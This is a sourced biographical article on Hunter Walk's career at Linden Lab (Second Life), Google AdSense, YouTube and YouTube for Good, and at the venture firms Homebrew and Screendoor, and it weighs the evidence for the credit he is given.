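# Hunter Walk's career: Linden Lab, Google, YouTube and Homebrew

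## Who is Hunter Walk, and what did Walk do at Linden Lab?

Hunter Walk is an American venture capitalist and blogger. He is a partner at Homebrew, a San Francisco firm that invests in companies at or near their start. He also backs new venture firms through Screendoor. Before that, he worked on consumer technology for about twelve years, first at Linden Lab, the company behind the virtual world Second Life, and then at Google and YouTube.

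The outline below follows the short biography on Walk's blog. Some dates and the job at Mattel come from *Hunter Walk*, a profile that the software vendor Affinity wrote after interviewing him.

| Period | Work or study |
|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Intern on the television talk show *Late Night with Conan O'Brien*, during the last year of a history degree at Vassar College |
| From 1995 | Analyst in management consulting |
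| After consulting | MBA at Stanford University, then video games at the toymaker Mattel |
| About 2000 to 2003 | Linden Lab |
| From 2003 | Google, on advertising matched to the content of web pages |
| From 2006 | YouTube, where he led consumer product management |
| From 2013 | Homebrew, which he founded with Satya Patel |

Walk's short biographies mention "a year" at the Conan O'Brien show, and Affinity lists him as a research assistant there. Walk (2021) specifies in *End of an Error* that it was a college internship during the show's second season, when the network was still renewing it a quarter at a time. He researched upcoming guests, watched their earlier appearances for stories they had already told, drafted questions and sometimes checked the facts in the monologue jokes. Several of the other interns took jobs on the show, but Walk went into consulting, a choice he now attributes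 to ego and some fear.

Affinity places Walk at Mattel between business school and Linden Lab, and says he came away convinced that people would come to online games for the game and stay for the community. Walk tends to leave Mattel out. It is missing from his blog, the biography he gave Startup Grind (2015) and the one Stanford Law School used for a speaker's page. Both biographies call Linden Lab his first job in Silicon Valley.

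### How Linden World became Second Life

Second Life is a three-dimensional simulated world that people enter over the internet and move through as animated figures called avatars. Linden Lab supplies the land and the building tools, and users make most of the rest, including the houses, clothes, games and furniture. The general term for such material is user-generated content.

Philip Rosedale, a former chief technology officer of the streaming company RealNetworks, founded Linden Lab in San Francisco in 1999. *The Virtual Whirl*, a 2010 history from Engadget, describes a company that at first had little direction and looked most convincing as a hardware business. Its staff were building "the Rig", a prototype haptic device that would let a person feel and act on a simulated space with the whole body. To test it, they wrote a simulated space that became known as Linden World. It had weather,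 birds that ate rocks, and snakes that ate the birds. Its crude avatars could fly, mainly because nobody wanted to animate climbing, and they could reshape the ground by throwing grenades.

Engadget's description of Second Life as something of an accident is only partly right. Wagner James Au's *The Making of Second Life* (2008) traces Rosedale's idea of a shared space in which people build things together to the early 1990s, and reports that he pitched versions of it to investors, without success, before Linden Lab existed. By Au's account, the staff dropped the Rig around the start of 2001. The Second Life Wiki's *History of Second Life* adds that other companies already held many patents in the field. The Rig therefore seems to have been a detour from an older ambition, although for a while the software's purpose was to support the hardware.

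The plan was still to make some sort of game. According to Engadget, that changed after a board meeting, and building became the product. Rosedale and Cory Ondrejka, the director of engineering, were presenting to the investors while Linden World was shown on the wall behind them. Other employees were logged in and building a giant snowman, then a crowd of small worshippers around it. The investors gradually stopped paying attention to the presentation because they were drawn to watching several people make one scene together, live.

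Linden Lab first showed the software publicly on 11 February 2002 at DEMO, a conference in Phoenix where start-ups had six minutes each on stage. This is the earliest dated event at which someone other than Walk places him at the company. Ondrejka (2008), in *demo 2002*, recalls going to the airport to meet Rosedale and Walk before the show. A closed trial, the alpha, began in March. Its first outside user was a graphic designer who went by the name Steller Sunshine. According to Engadget, she had built a game by the time the staff came in the next morning, but Robin Harper, the company's head of marketing, remembered her first creation as a beanstalk. Harper's account is much earlier than Engadget's. She wrote it in February 2003 in reply to a user's question, which is in the company's forum archive as Zeeman (2003), *Quick question (for the oldest members)*.

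Linden Lab had a commercial reason to leave the building to users. Rosedale told the magazine Red Herring in October 2002 that the company could not afford to join "the content rat race", in which rival publishers paid professionals to keep adding to their worlds. In the same article, an analyst at UBS Warburg doubted that the average person would want to do that work. The analyst had a point, since Walk himself later wrote of Second Life's "perpetually plateaued consumer adoption", and he counts Minecraft and Roblox as far more successful versions of the same idea.

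Second Life's closed beta followed in November 2002, its open beta in April 2003 and its commercial launch on 23 June 2003, according to a later instalment of Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl*. Linden Lab still runs Second Life.

### The work of the "non-engineer"

Linden Lab had 15 staff in February 2002, according to *A Story of Virtual Creation*, a piece from that year by the television channel TechTV, which the Second Life Wiki reprints. The company's press releases described its development team as strong in physics, 3D graphics and networking. Walk had none of these specialities. In *Avatars Don't Poop But You Can Be Sure The Metaverse Will Have Toilets*, a 2021 essay on what older virtual worlds can teach the builders of new ones, he calls himself the "non-engineer" and says he did "a little of a lot, and a lot of a little".

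Walk's steady role was product management, which meant working out with the engineers what the software should do and in what order to build it. He does not say which decisions were his. Don Clark of the Wall Street Journal described some of the company's decisions in a May 2002 profile, which the Second Life Wiki also reprints. The company ruled out bodies with five heads because it wanted recognisable humans. It had users make their avatars dance by triggering small gestures from the keyboard, rather than playing a flashy ready-made routine, so that no two people would dance alike. Rosedale refused to let people pay real money for more resources inside the world, on the grounds that a billionaire would then build something very large and very boring. Clark credits these choices to Rosedale and the team and does not mention Walk.

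Walk also wrote the first community standards, the rules on how users may behave. Writing and enforcing rules for conduct and content is now its own field, called trust and safety.

A world that its users build needs rules of this sort early because the company running it can't know in advance what they will make. In a conventional game, paid designers create every object and every possible action, so they can prevent much misbehavior through the design. If they give players no way to lock someone in a room, nobody gets locked in a room. Linden Lab gave people general-purpose tools, and the alpha had no permissions and no notion of ownership. According to a fan-run Second Life Wiki, users could "edit" one another's avatars as if they were furniture, and Steller Sunshine amused herself by throwing a fellow tester off cliffs. This was a joke among a couple of dozen invited testers, but it would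 have been harassment among paying strangers, and the software of the time would still have allowed it.

Code could deal with some of this. Clark describes locks for private spaces, ratings that users could give each other, and a kind of calling card that its owner could revoke to cut off an unwelcome acquaintance. Other questions were not technical. Rosedale expected some users to go about naked and some groups to require clothing in certain areas. The company also planned to expel people for harassing others, and could identify them from their credit-card details. But expelling a paying customer for misconduct requires a written definition of misconduct, and Walk, by his own account, wrote Linden Lab's.

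The third task was negotiating the licence for a physics engine, the software that calculates how simulated objects fall, collide and come to rest. Clark watched Rosedale drop a stone ball on grass, where it thudded, then turn it to wood and drop it on a panel, where it made a hollow knock. Effects like these were a selling point, and they depended partly on the licensed engine. Walk does not name the supplier, but an old version of Wikipedia's *Resident (Second Life)* says Second Life ran on Havok, a commercial engine, so the licence was probably for that.

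The last item was predicting when an unmodified $400 Dell desktop would meet the minimum specification. Much of the business depended on this. Linden Lab's servers sent out compressed mathematical descriptions of the scene, and each user's computer had to turn them into pictures, which took a strong processor and graphics card. Ondrejka recalls that no laptop of early 2002 ran the software at all well, so for the DEMO show the company shipped in high-end Dells and carried top-of-the-line graphics cards to Phoenix. A few months later Rosedale estimated that ordinary users would need a one-gigahertz processor and a broadband line. Meanwhile he was telling reporters that the world would appeal to "soccer moms or teenage girls", who were unlikely to own a gaming machine. Most of the intended customers could therefore join only around the time a cheap family PC became good enough. Walk does not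 record the forecast or whether it proved accurate.

This list of duties comes from Walk himself and is plausible for a company of 15. His job title varies by source. He is the "founding product and marketing guy" on Stanford Law School's page, a "founding member" of the product and marketing team on his blog, and "director of everything non-engineering" in the Affinity interview. "Founding" can only refer to the function, since Rosedale started the company and Walk mentions at least one colleague, Frank Filipanits, who was there before him. Marketing also had a more senior head from 16 April 2002, when Linden Lab (2002) announced Harper's appointment as senior vice president. Au's list of early hires includes "a late-night talk show producer". If that is Walk, the description overstates his role, which was an internship.

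### Who chose the name

Engadget gives Walk more credit than any other outside account does. It says that the difficult job of turning a limited alpha into a commercial product "went to Hunter Walk, late of Mattel and the Conan O'Brien show", and that this work included replacing the name Linden World with Second Life, which many of the staff disliked. It does not say who chose the new name.

Harper more or less does, in two statements she wrote about it on the company's forums. The original threads are gone, and both statements survive only as quotations on other sites. In the one quoted in the old Wikipedia article, Harper says that one of her jobs was finding the words for the new world, including its name, and that the discussions were usually between "me, Philip, Hunter and Peter", with comments from everyone else. Philip is Rosedale and Hunter is evidently Walk. The same group also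 had to decide what to call the customers. They rejected "users" because it ignored how much customers contributed, "members" as boring, "citizens" as too political and "players" as too much like a game, and chose "residents".

The other statement, which the official Second Life Wiki quotes at length, explains the reasoning without naming anyone. The group first argued over whether to use a place name, which would give a sense of destination, or a descriptive name, which would help people understand an unfamiliar product. Harper liked Sansara, from a Sanskrit word she translated as "ever changing world". The group chose the descriptive approach and tried variations on Terra, Viva and life. They kept returning to "Life2", which they turned into Second Life.

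Harper's account should carry more weight, because she was present for the discussions and Engadget was writing eight years later. She describes Walk as one of four regular participants in a decision that was formally part of her job. The two accounts don't really conflict, since turning the alpha into a product to sell was bound to raise the question of a new name. According to press releases, Harper arrived in April 2002 and Linden Lab announced the name on 30 October, so the discussions took place between those dates. Walk was at the company for at least part of that time.

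### When Walk left

The accounts don't establish whether Walk was still at Linden Lab when Second Life launched on 23 June 2003, because none gives the month he left. Walk says he spent "nearly three years" there and joined Google in 2003, which puts his start between early 2000 and early 2001. Affinity says he started in 2000. He would have left before the launch if he started that spring, but a few months after it if he started that December. Affinity describes him as "launching" Second Life, but the word could just as easily refer to the years of preparation.

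According to Affinity, Linden Lab grew to about 50 people during Walk's time there. If so, most of the hiring came late, because Clark found only 15 staff in May 2002. Affinity says Walk moved to Google because he wanted experience at a larger company and a chance to work on something that millions of people would use. Google then employed about a thousand people.

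## What did Walk do at Google and YouTube?

Walk joined Google around November or December 2003, based on the "nine years, two months" he counted when he left in early 2013. This makes it more likely that he was still at Linden Lab when Second Life launched in June 2003, unless he took a long break between the two jobs. He first worked on AdSense, Google's system for placing ads on other people's websites, then moved to YouTube in January 2007.

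### How AdSense works

Google already sold text ads beside its own search results, where the words someone types are a good guide to what they want. AdSense extended this to pages Google did not own. Nobody has typed a search there, so the software has to work out the subject from the page itself and match ads to it. This is called contextual advertising.

Google opened AdSense to ordinary website owners on 18 June 2003, after announcing a version for publishers that March (Google, 2003). Website owners applied online and waited for Google's editorial staff to review their sites. They then pasted a small piece of code into their pages, and Google filled the space with ads from the more than 100,000 businesses that already advertised on its search engine. The software scans each page for keywords and picks relevant ads, according to Business Insider India's *Inside The Early Acquisition That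 Helped Make Google A $200 Billion Company* (2013). Advertisers bid for the space, and according to Google's *How AdSense works*, the highest-paying ads appear. In Walk's years, advertisers typically paid when a reader clicked an ad, and Google passed part of the money on to the website owner.

Google did not disclose publishers' share of AdSense revenue until May 2010. Google's *The AdSense revenue share* (2010) then put it at 68% for ads placed beside web content and said it had not changed since 2003. That share therefore applied while Walk worked on AdSense, although major publishers could negotiate their own terms.

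In an invented example, readers open a small site's pages 10,000 times in a month and click on an ad 0.5% of the time, which makes 50 clicks. If each click costs the advertiser $0.40, advertisers pay $20. The publisher receives 68%, or $13.60, and Google keeps $6.40.

The percentage matters less to a publisher than it might seem, because total ad revenue depends a good deal on how well the ads suit the page. Google pointed out in the same announcement that 68% of $100 is more than 80% of $50. If better matching raised the click rate in the example from 0.5% to 0.6%, advertisers would pay $24 and the publisher would get $16.32, with no change in the split.

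Google has since changed how it calculates publishers' share of ad spending, but the share is about the same. Under the system Taylor (2023) announced in *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, Google's ad-buying service first keeps an average of 15%, and the publisher gets 80% of the rest. If an advertiser spends $20, the service keeps $3 and the publisher gets 80% of the remaining $17, which is still $13.60. The larger change was that Google would pay publishers mainly per ad display instead of per click.

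### Walk's part in AdSense

Others had created AdSense before Walk arrived, and its self-service version had been open for about five months. Fortune's *AdSense developer leaves Google* (2007) traces it to Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Susan Wojcicki, who were already working on the idea when the product manager Gokul Rajaram joined them in January 2003. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdSense Creator Moves On* quotes Rajaram recalling that the team began as "just me and four engineers" and had less than six months to launch. Google also bought Applied Semantics in 2003, and Walk later wrote that its staff and technology had sped AdSense up.

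In *Thank You Susan* (2024), Walk writes that he wanted a marketing job at Google but spent about a year on the business side instead. He was about to transfer to product marketing when Wojcicki recruited him to her AdSense product group. That leaves roughly two years in product before YouTube. The short biography he gave Startup Grind describes him as "managing product and sales efforts for AdSense", which could suggest that he ran both sides at once. The speaker's note in Inman's *We're all global citizens now* (2013) has similar wording and probably came from him too.

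The product needed sales work, since sites with more than 20 million page views a month could qualify for a premium service with dedicated account staff. At the rates in the example above, a site of that size would bring in $40,000 a month from advertisers, enough to justify that service. Walk worked on the product early in its life, but his title, the size of his team and any feature he was responsible for are unknown, as is whether he looked after premium accounts. The product became important to Google. By the last quarter of 2012, ads on partner sites brought in $3.44 billion, 27% of the company's revenue, according to Business Insider India.

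### YouTube after the acquisition

Google bought YouTube in 2006 for $1.65 billion. Walk's biographies date his time at YouTube from the acquisition, but he wrote in *YouTube*, a blog post from April 2007, that he had moved there in January to help after the deal. He said his contacts at Google and knowledge of the company were helping YouTube work with its new owner.

In the same post, Walk explained how YouTube had grown so quickly. Almost all of the original product, design and engineering staff had worked together at PayPal or its owner, eBay. When YouTube needed more people, they brought in other former colleagues whose abilities they already knew. This saved time, lowered the risk of a bad hire and avoided the difficulty of getting used to strangers.

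The reunion is a good explanation of how a small company kept up with its own growth. It doesn't explain why so many people wanted to watch and upload videos, and many start-ups have hired their founders' friends without growing as YouTube did. Walk called the reunion only "a reason" that YouTube scaled, and he had been there for about three months, so he hadn't seen most of what he was describing. But the post is useful evidence about who deserves credit, because he attributes YouTube's early growth to people who were there before him.

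Walk led consumer product management, which presumably covered the parts of YouTube that viewers and uploaders used, rather than the tools for advertisers. Much of the work in those years was making YouTube available beyond the desktop computer. In *Apple + YouTube, Round 3*, Walk (2007) listed three steps with Apple: YouTube on the Apple TV, a box that connects to a television; YouTube on the iPhone; and, that August, direct uploads from Apple's iMovie editing program. He summarized them as "getting video out and taking video in" and congratulated "the team", but did not say what he had contributed.

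By 2009 he was director of product management and was announcing such changes himself. Engadget reported from the NewTeeVee Live conference that Walk had promised 1080p video, which has a little over twice as many pixels as the 720p that YouTube had added a year earlier. YouTube would also convert older videos that people had uploaded in 1080p. The extra detail made the most difference on large screens, and Engadget connected it with YouTube's push into the living room. The report shows that Walk spoke for the product, but not who decided on the upgrade or carried it out.

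### "Traffic by 40x"

Intercom's *Hunter Walk on product management*, the introduction to a podcast interview, credits Walk with increasing YouTube's traffic 40-fold while his product team grew from three people to more than 30. Intercom, a software company, gives no source or dates for either figure and does not specify whether "traffic" means visitors, videos watched or hours of viewing.

The growth is believable. A 40-fold rise over the six years from January 2007 is about 85% a year, and YouTube was already serving more than 2 billion videos a day in 2010, according to Silicon UK's *YouTube Co-Founder Leaves Chief Executive Role*. But the words "he increased" credit Walk with growth that had many causes. YouTube was growing very fast before he came. Its users made the videos, its engineers kept the servers running and Google paid the bills. Walk also worked under two successive heads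 of YouTube, Chad Hurley and Salar Kamangar. Phones contributed too. The iPhone was not yet on sale when he started, and mobile devices later accounted for a quarter of all YouTube's traffic, according to a headline from the technology site 9to5Google.

Good product decisions probably did add to the total. Estimating how much would require knowing which decisions were his and what traffic would have been without them, and nobody has published that information. The team's growth is no better a measure of his skill, since a company whose audience multiplies will usually hire more product managers whoever is in charge.

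The size of Walk's team is a little uncertain. 9to5Google, summarising a Bloomberg interview, reported in 2012 that he managed "roughly a dozen engineers". Product managers and engineers are different groups, and the two counts may come from different years, so both could be right.

### YouTube for Good

There is much better evidence of Walk's role in YouTube for Good, an effort to make the site more useful to charities, teachers and activists. In *Video Websites Catering to Social Good Groups*, a report for the American public broadcaster PBS, Wise (2012) wrote that Walk had "spearheaded" the effort in 2011. Other journalists who interviewed him in 2012 described him as its leader.

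YouTube's philanthropic work relied on staff volunteering their time rather than on a dedicated department. Google let employees spend a fifth of their working week on side projects, and according to Bloomberg, Walk had persuaded about a fifth of YouTube's 1,000 or so staff to give some of that time. If all 200 had given a full day a week, their work would have equalled 40 full-time jobs, but the real figure was probably lower. Hoffberger's *How YouTube can create social change* reports that Walk told Forbes he did not want a small group of employees dedicated to philanthropy. He wanted everyone designing a product for individuals to consider whether it would also work for a nonprofit.

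Accredited nonprofits got a "donate" button, live streaming, longer videos, customer support by email and the ability to lay a call to action over a video. In July 2012, *Let us help turn your video views into action* (Raghavan, 2012) announced monthly online training and a change to annotations, the clickable boxes that pop up inside a video. Annotations had previously linked only to other parts of YouTube. They could now also link to a petition on Change.org or a classroom appeal on DonorsChoose, so viewers could act right after watching a campaign video.

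More than 17,000 nonprofits in four countries had joined by June 2012. Walk told Wise that hundreds of them had passed a million views across all their videos, and dozens had passed 10 million. Those with over a million views were at most a few per cent of the total, and Walk said he wanted to raise the numbers tenfold.

Walk partly agreed that views are a weak measure of social good. He told Forbes that moving a hundred viewers to act was worth more than reaching hundreds of thousands. But he told Wise that he would debate anyone who thought millions of people could engage with a three-minute video without producing change, because he saw "awareness leading to action leading to activism" all the time. One of his examples was *Caine's Arcade*, a short film about a nine-year-old who built a games arcade out of cardboard. Thousands of viewers gave to the boy's college fund. The film shows that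 a video can raise money, but it spread because people liked it, and there is no sign that YouTube for Good contributed much to its spread.

### The face-blurring tool

On 18 July 2012 YouTube introduced a tool that blurred the faces in a video. Being identifiable in a video could be dangerous. Gregory (2012), of the human rights group WITNESS, quoted an activist from the Syrian city of Homs who said that government teams studied protest videos posted online. While one of the activist's friends was being tortured, an interrogator showed him footage of himself at a rally he denied attending.

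To use the tool, the uploader chose a video, clicked a button under "Blur All Faces" and watched a preview. Saving the result made a new copy, and the uploader could then delete the original. YouTube warned in its announcement that the software could miss faces because of the angle, lighting, obstructions or poor picture quality, and advised people who were unhappy with the preview to keep the video private.

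WITNESS tried it within weeks, and WITNESS's *Tips for Activists Using the YouTube Face Blur Tool* (2012) reported good but imperfect results:

| Test video | Processing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protest in Egypt with dozens of people, about 1 minute | About 30 minutes | Blurred virtually every face, but missed a few towards the end |
| Scene in low light, 16 seconds | About 5 minutes | Caught almost everyone except people in masks |
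| Interview with one person, about 1 minute | About 5 minutes | Covered the face completely, and the subtitles with it |

Even a few faces missed by the software could be disastrous for the people shown. The tool could not disguise a voice, and users could not choose which areas to blur. They also had to upload the footage first, so the tool was no help if the police seized the phone before then. If someone kept the original on YouTube, the company said it would have to hand the video over if it received a valid court order. WITNESS could not confirm YouTube's claim that the blurring was extremely hard to reverse.

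WITNESS's tests were few and informal, and the organisation had a stake in the subject. It had lobbied YouTube for years for a face-blurring feature and had helped make ObscuraCam, a phone app that did much the same job. Its finding that YouTube's larger blur covered moving faces better than ObscuraCam's is more persuasive because it favoured the competing product.

YouTube closed one of the main gaps in 2016, when it let users draw a box around a face or number plate and have the software follow it. Hargrave (2016), in *How to Use YouTube’s New Blurring Feature to Protect Identities*, found that the software often lost track of moving objects and needed correcting by hand. Disguising a voice still took separate software.

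It is fair to say that the 2012 face-blurring tool came out of an effort Walk led, but no first-hand source shows that he proposed or designed it. Bloomberg credited the tool to YouTube for Good, as did a Fast Company interview that survives as Innovation Toronto's *YouTube For Good Wants You To Watch World-Changing Films Alongside Cat Videos*. Both articles drew on conversations with Walk. YouTube's own announcement carries the name of Amanda Conway, a policy associate, and mentions neither Walk nor his programme. It cites a WITNESS report in which the group had complained that no video-sharing site offered such a feature. According to Hargrave, the 2016 version used the same underlying technology that blurs faces in Google Maps, so engineers elsewhere in Google may have done some of the hardest work.

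### Leaving Google

Walk's departure became public on 7 February 2013. TechCrunch's *Hunter Walk Leaves Google After 9 Years To Start VC Firm* (2013) reported that he was starting Homebrew with Satya Patel, another former Google employee. Walk had written his farewell email before he was ready to discuss the firm, and told colleagues that he had no "next adventure" to announce. He posted the email on his blog under the title *I'm Feeling Lucky*.

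He thanked Joan Braddi, Wojcicki, Hurley and Kamangar for taking him into their teams. The last three match his moves to AdSense and YouTube, so Braddi was probably his manager during the first year on the business side. He looked forward to YouTube becoming the "first global livingroom", a more modest hope than the year before, when he had also spoken to Bloomberg of a global classroom and town square.

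In one sentence of advice on products in his goodbye email, Walk wrote that Google's best efforts came from a "desire to thrill our users, not from fear of competitors". The sentence is weak evidence of how he made decisions over nine years, because people tend to be generous in goodbye emails and he named no product that had suffered from fear and no rival that Google had worried about too much.

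## How was Homebrew founded, and how does it invest?

Walk left Google to start Homebrew with Satya Patel. For its first nine years, it was a conventional seed fund that bought small stakes in young companies, mostly with money from outside investors.

### How a seed fund makes money

Most of a seed fund's money comes from limited partners, such as university endowments, charitable foundations and funds-of-funds, which pool money to invest in several venture funds. The general partners run the fund and pick the companies. They usually charge a management fee of about 2% of the fund each year and keep about 20% of any profit, which investors call carried interest. Walk (2015) wrote in *What a New VC’s Goals Look Like* that it would take 5 to 10 years to judge Homebrew's performance.

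Most of the companies fail or sell for very little, so a few large winners have to cover the losses. According to machine-generated extracts on the site Deciphr, Patel told the venture capital podcast 20VC (2023) that investors like him are "in the business of losing money".

Homebrew's first fund was $35 million. If it holds 10% of a company that sells for $350 million, the fund receives $35 million, enough to return the limited partners' capital even if every other company in the fund is worthless. At the same stake, ten companies, about half the fund's total, would have to be sold for $35 million each to bring in the same amount.

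Holding 10% until the sale is hard because a growing company keeps selling new shares. If the fund starts with 12.5% and the company sells a fifth of itself to new investors in each of three later rounds, the fund's stake falls to 6.4%, and the company has to sell for about $547 million to return the fund. A seed fund can slow this by buying more shares in later rounds. Homebrew reserved two-thirds of its first fund for that purpose, according to StrictlyVC's *Hunter Walk on Thinking Longer Term*, an interview from about a year after the fund closed.

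### The first fund

Patel met Walk at Google, where Patel was a senior product manager for AdSense. He then spent four years as an investor at the venture firm Battery Ventures. He was making investments there by 2007, so he left AdSense at about the time Walk moved to YouTube. He later became Twitter's vice-president of product and stepped down in the summer of 2012. Patel told 20VC that he and Walk began discussing a joint venture that same summer, at one of their regular breakfasts.

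Walk and Patel started raising money in January 2013, while Walk's departure from Google was still private, according to StrictlyVC's *Homebrew Separates Itself from the Pack*. On 6 February, *Google and Twitter execs form VC fund* (Primack, 2013) reported a target of $25 million. The fund closed in late April with $35 million. In July, *Homebrew closes debut fund* (Primack, 2013) reported that most of the money came from funds-of-funds and that Walk and Patel had put in about 2%, or about $700,000.

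Homebrew opened to the public on 17 July. The Next Web's *Hunter Walk and Satya Patel confirm $35M fund for Homebrew* (2013) described a plan for at most ten investments a year, of $250,000 to $800,000 each. Walk and Patel would lead the rounds, setting the terms and putting in a large part of the money, and take board seats. By October they were aiming to back 20 to 25 companies with the whole fund and own 10 to 15% of each. Walk told StrictlyVC that plenty of people wanted to invest $50,000 to $250,000, but few would lead a round before there was much data.

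They seem to have kept to this. Holding back two-thirds of the fund left about $11.7 million for first investments. Homebrew had backed 17 companies by 2015, which works out at an average of nearly $690,000 each before fees, well within the planned range.

Both of Primack's reports said Homebrew planned to incubate about half of its portfolio companies, presumably helping to create them in-house, and to invest in the other half as an ordinary seed investor. The February report, which drew on documents Primack had seen, also mentioned shared office space and a small share of the carried interest for the founders. The Next Web's launch report, published two weeks after Primack's second article, does not mention incubation and describes investing in existing teams. The same is true of StrictlyVC's October profile and Homebrew's announcements of its second and third funds.

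There is no sign that Homebrew incubated half of its first portfolio, or any of it. Walk and Patel probably dropped the idea before the launch. They may have dropped it even before Primack's July article, since Walk declined to comment and the article could have repeated the February plan. Neither partner appears to have explained the change.

### The "Bottom Up Economy"

In its fundraising documents, Homebrew promised to back companies that would "enable the people-based economy". By the launch, Walk and Patel were calling it the Bottom Up Economy. VentureBeat quoted Walk at the time as arguing that technology had long been so costly, complex and rigid that it mainly benefited large corporations. As it became cheaper and easier to use, he said, a team of five or fifty could compete with an organisation many times its size. Homebrew therefore looked to invest in small-business software, online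 marketplaces and tools that developers could build on. One early investment was Plaid, which makes it easier for developers to build financial apps.

Homebrew's name refers to the Homebrew Computer Club, a 1970s hobbyist group whose meetings helped give rise to Apple and other personal-computer companies.

*Hello from Homebrew* (Homebrew, 2013) presents the thesis as a continuation of Walk's career, since Second Life, AdSense and YouTube all gave people tools to build an audience, a community and an income from their creativity. The description fits all three products. But the post also credits each partner with "nearly 25 years" of work on these ideas, which cannot have been true in 2013, so someone has rewritten it since. The partners may have noticed the link to Walk's earlier jobs only after they chose the thesis.

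The thesis also excludes very little. In 2014 Walk described bitcoin as a bottom-up currency and drones as bottom-up satellites. Homebrew's later investments include Shield AI, which makes software for autonomous military aircraft, and MatX, which designs chips for large language models. MatX's founders say they are willing to sacrifice performance on small models and low-volume work, which small customers would be most likely to need. Both companies could be excellent investments, but it isn't easy to see either as making tools for the little guy.

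### Later funds

| Fund | Date | Size | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homebrew I | April 2013 | $35 million | Limited partners, mostly funds-of-funds |
| Homebrew II | 2015 | $50 million, plus $35 million for later rounds | Endowments, foundations and funds-of-funds |
| Homebrew III | February 2018 | $90 million | The limited partners of Homebrew II |
| Homebrew Forever | February 2022 | Undisclosed | Walk and Patel |

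Homebrew's $90 million third fund was only slightly larger than the $85 million total of its second fund and a separate fund called Moonshine, which Axios (2018) pointed out were combined into a single vehicle the third time. The second fund was $50 million. Moonshine, raised in 2015, added $35 million, which Homebrew's announcement of the second fund set aside for further investments in companies it had already invested in. Walk and Patel expected to invest the third fund over four years instead of three, which meant they had slightly less to spend each year.

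In 2017 Patel announced on stage that Homebrew would raise its next fund by selling a digital currency. He then backed down and said the partners had only discussed it "at a partner meeting or two" (Wieczner, 2017, *VC Firm Homebrew Considering an ICO to Raise its Next Fund*). They raised the money in the usual way.

Homebrew changed most in 2022, when Walk and Patel stopped raising money from limited partners. In *Homebrew Forever*, Homebrew (2022) explained that the obvious next step was a larger fund, and that the partners thought they could succeed with one but "weren't 100% sure we could be happy". They also argued that investors once had to write a large cheque to earn the right to advise a founder, but that founders now often took money from one person and advice from another. In the 20VC interview, they recalled limited partners who praised them for keeping their funds small and then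 asked to put twice as much into the next one.

Newcomer's *Going Evergreen (w/Hunter Walk)* noted that the change drastically reduced the money they could invest and ended the management fees that would have paid them while their companies matured. Walk told 20VC they planned ten to twelve investments a year. Homebrew's website now says 90% of its investments are between $100,000 and $500,000. At that pace, they would invest roughly $1 million to $6 million in a typical year. By comparison, the third fund could spend an average of $22.5 million a year, including fees and later rounds.

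In return, they have no target for how much of a company to own, so they can take whatever small stake a founder has to offer. They also no longer have to justify their choices to anyone else. But they left open the possibility of taking outside money again, describing the new vehicle as holding only their own capital "for now".

### Winners, losers and missing numbers

Homebrew's best-known investment is probably Chime, a financial-services company now listed on the Nasdaq. Homebrew's website also lists the sales of the self-driving car company Cruise to General Motors and the wifi company eero to Amazon. Homebrew led the first funding round of Graphite, which makes tools for reviewing software code, and held a board seat until the AI coding company Cursor bought Graphite in December 2025. Among the companies still private, MatX raised $500 million in February 2026 and Shield AI raised $2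 billion in March, according to Homebrew's blog. A large funding round shows that other investors value a company highly, but early investors usually receive no money from it.

Shyp, which collected, packed and posted parcels for its customers, is a counterexample. Homebrew led its seed round in September 2013 and invested again the next summer, when Homebrew's *Mo’ Money, Mo’ Packages* (2014) reported that "the boulder is moving up the hill". The company directory Seedtable says Shyp operated until 2018. Shyp is not on Homebrew's list of exits.

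The list is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate, and it is not much better on the successes, because it gives no prices. It includes both Cruise and Cove, a start-up whose team joined Microsoft in March 2026, but a reader cannot tell whether Homebrew made a large profit or got back only a little of its money. Walk has called the first fund "quite successful" and 20VC advertised "stellar returns", but no audited figures are public. The best outside evidence is that all of the second fund's limited partners invested in the third. However, Axios wrote in 2018 that it was still too soon to judge the returns, and took the renewed support as a sign that Homebrew had stuck to its promised strategy.

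### Screendoor

In his 2013 launch post, Walk hoped that other people who had built companies would join Homebrew in future funds, but that did not happen. By 2021 he described Homebrew as designed not to add partners or outlive its founders, and he had found another way to help new investors get started.

Screendoor, which Walk and Patel launched that June with eight other investors, puts money into new venture firms. In *We Raised $50m+ To Back New Venture Capitalists*, Walk (2021) said it would back people from under-represented groups and explained why they struggled to raise money. A first fund might total $5 million to $50 million, while a large institution might want to invest at least $10 million at a time. Institutions also want a track record, which a new manager cannot build without a fund. Screendoor splits institutions' money into smaller commitments, initially about 15 of $500,000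 to $5 million each, according to Teknovation.biz's *Screendoor new venture fund investing in other venture funds*. By March 2022 it had $87 million and had made nine investments. The ten founding investors put in their own money and took no fees or carried interest from this first fund.

The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, since established investors choose which newcomers to fund. Walk's answer was partly procedural. Two of the ten investors and one limited partner sit on the committee that makes the recommendations, no single investor can approve or block an applicant, and the new firms do not have to share their deals. "We're funding our competition," Walk told Garfinkle (2025) in *How Screendoor became a key signal for emerging VC talent*, and he says he wants the new firms to be good enough to beat Homebrew.

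Screendoor says every manager it backed who has tried to raise another fund has succeeded. Garfinkle also cites data from PitchBook, a data company, showing that only 33% of managers who raised a first fund in 2021 have raised a second. The two figures are not comparable, because PitchBook includes managers who have not yet tried to raise another fund, while Screendoor counts only those who have. Garfinkle does not say how many of Screendoor's managers have tried. Raising a second fund shows that a manager can persuade investors, which Screendoor's reputation makes easier, but it is little evidence yet of good returns.

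### "Pre-consensus" investing

Walk's 2026 advice to new managers starts from the size of the biggest venture firms. Thirty firms took 74% of the money that limited partners committed in the first half of 2025, according to PitchBook figures in Garfinkle's article. When a few firms control that much money, they largely decide which start-ups can raise a large round. A "consensus" investment is a company those firms already agree on.

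In *For Early Stage VCs, Non-consensus is Too Risky*, Walk (2026) argues that it has become very hard for seed investors to back a company that large venture firms do not want. A seed investor can pay for the first year or two, but the company then needs more money, and too few large firms have unusual tastes. The seed investor must either keep paying, which ties up too much of a small fund in a few companies, or find money outside traditional venture capital. Walk's compromise is "pre-consensus" investing, or backing a company that large firms will want within 6 to 24 months. He thinks this mostly means noticing a trend early, although an investor and a persuasive founder can sometimes help start one.

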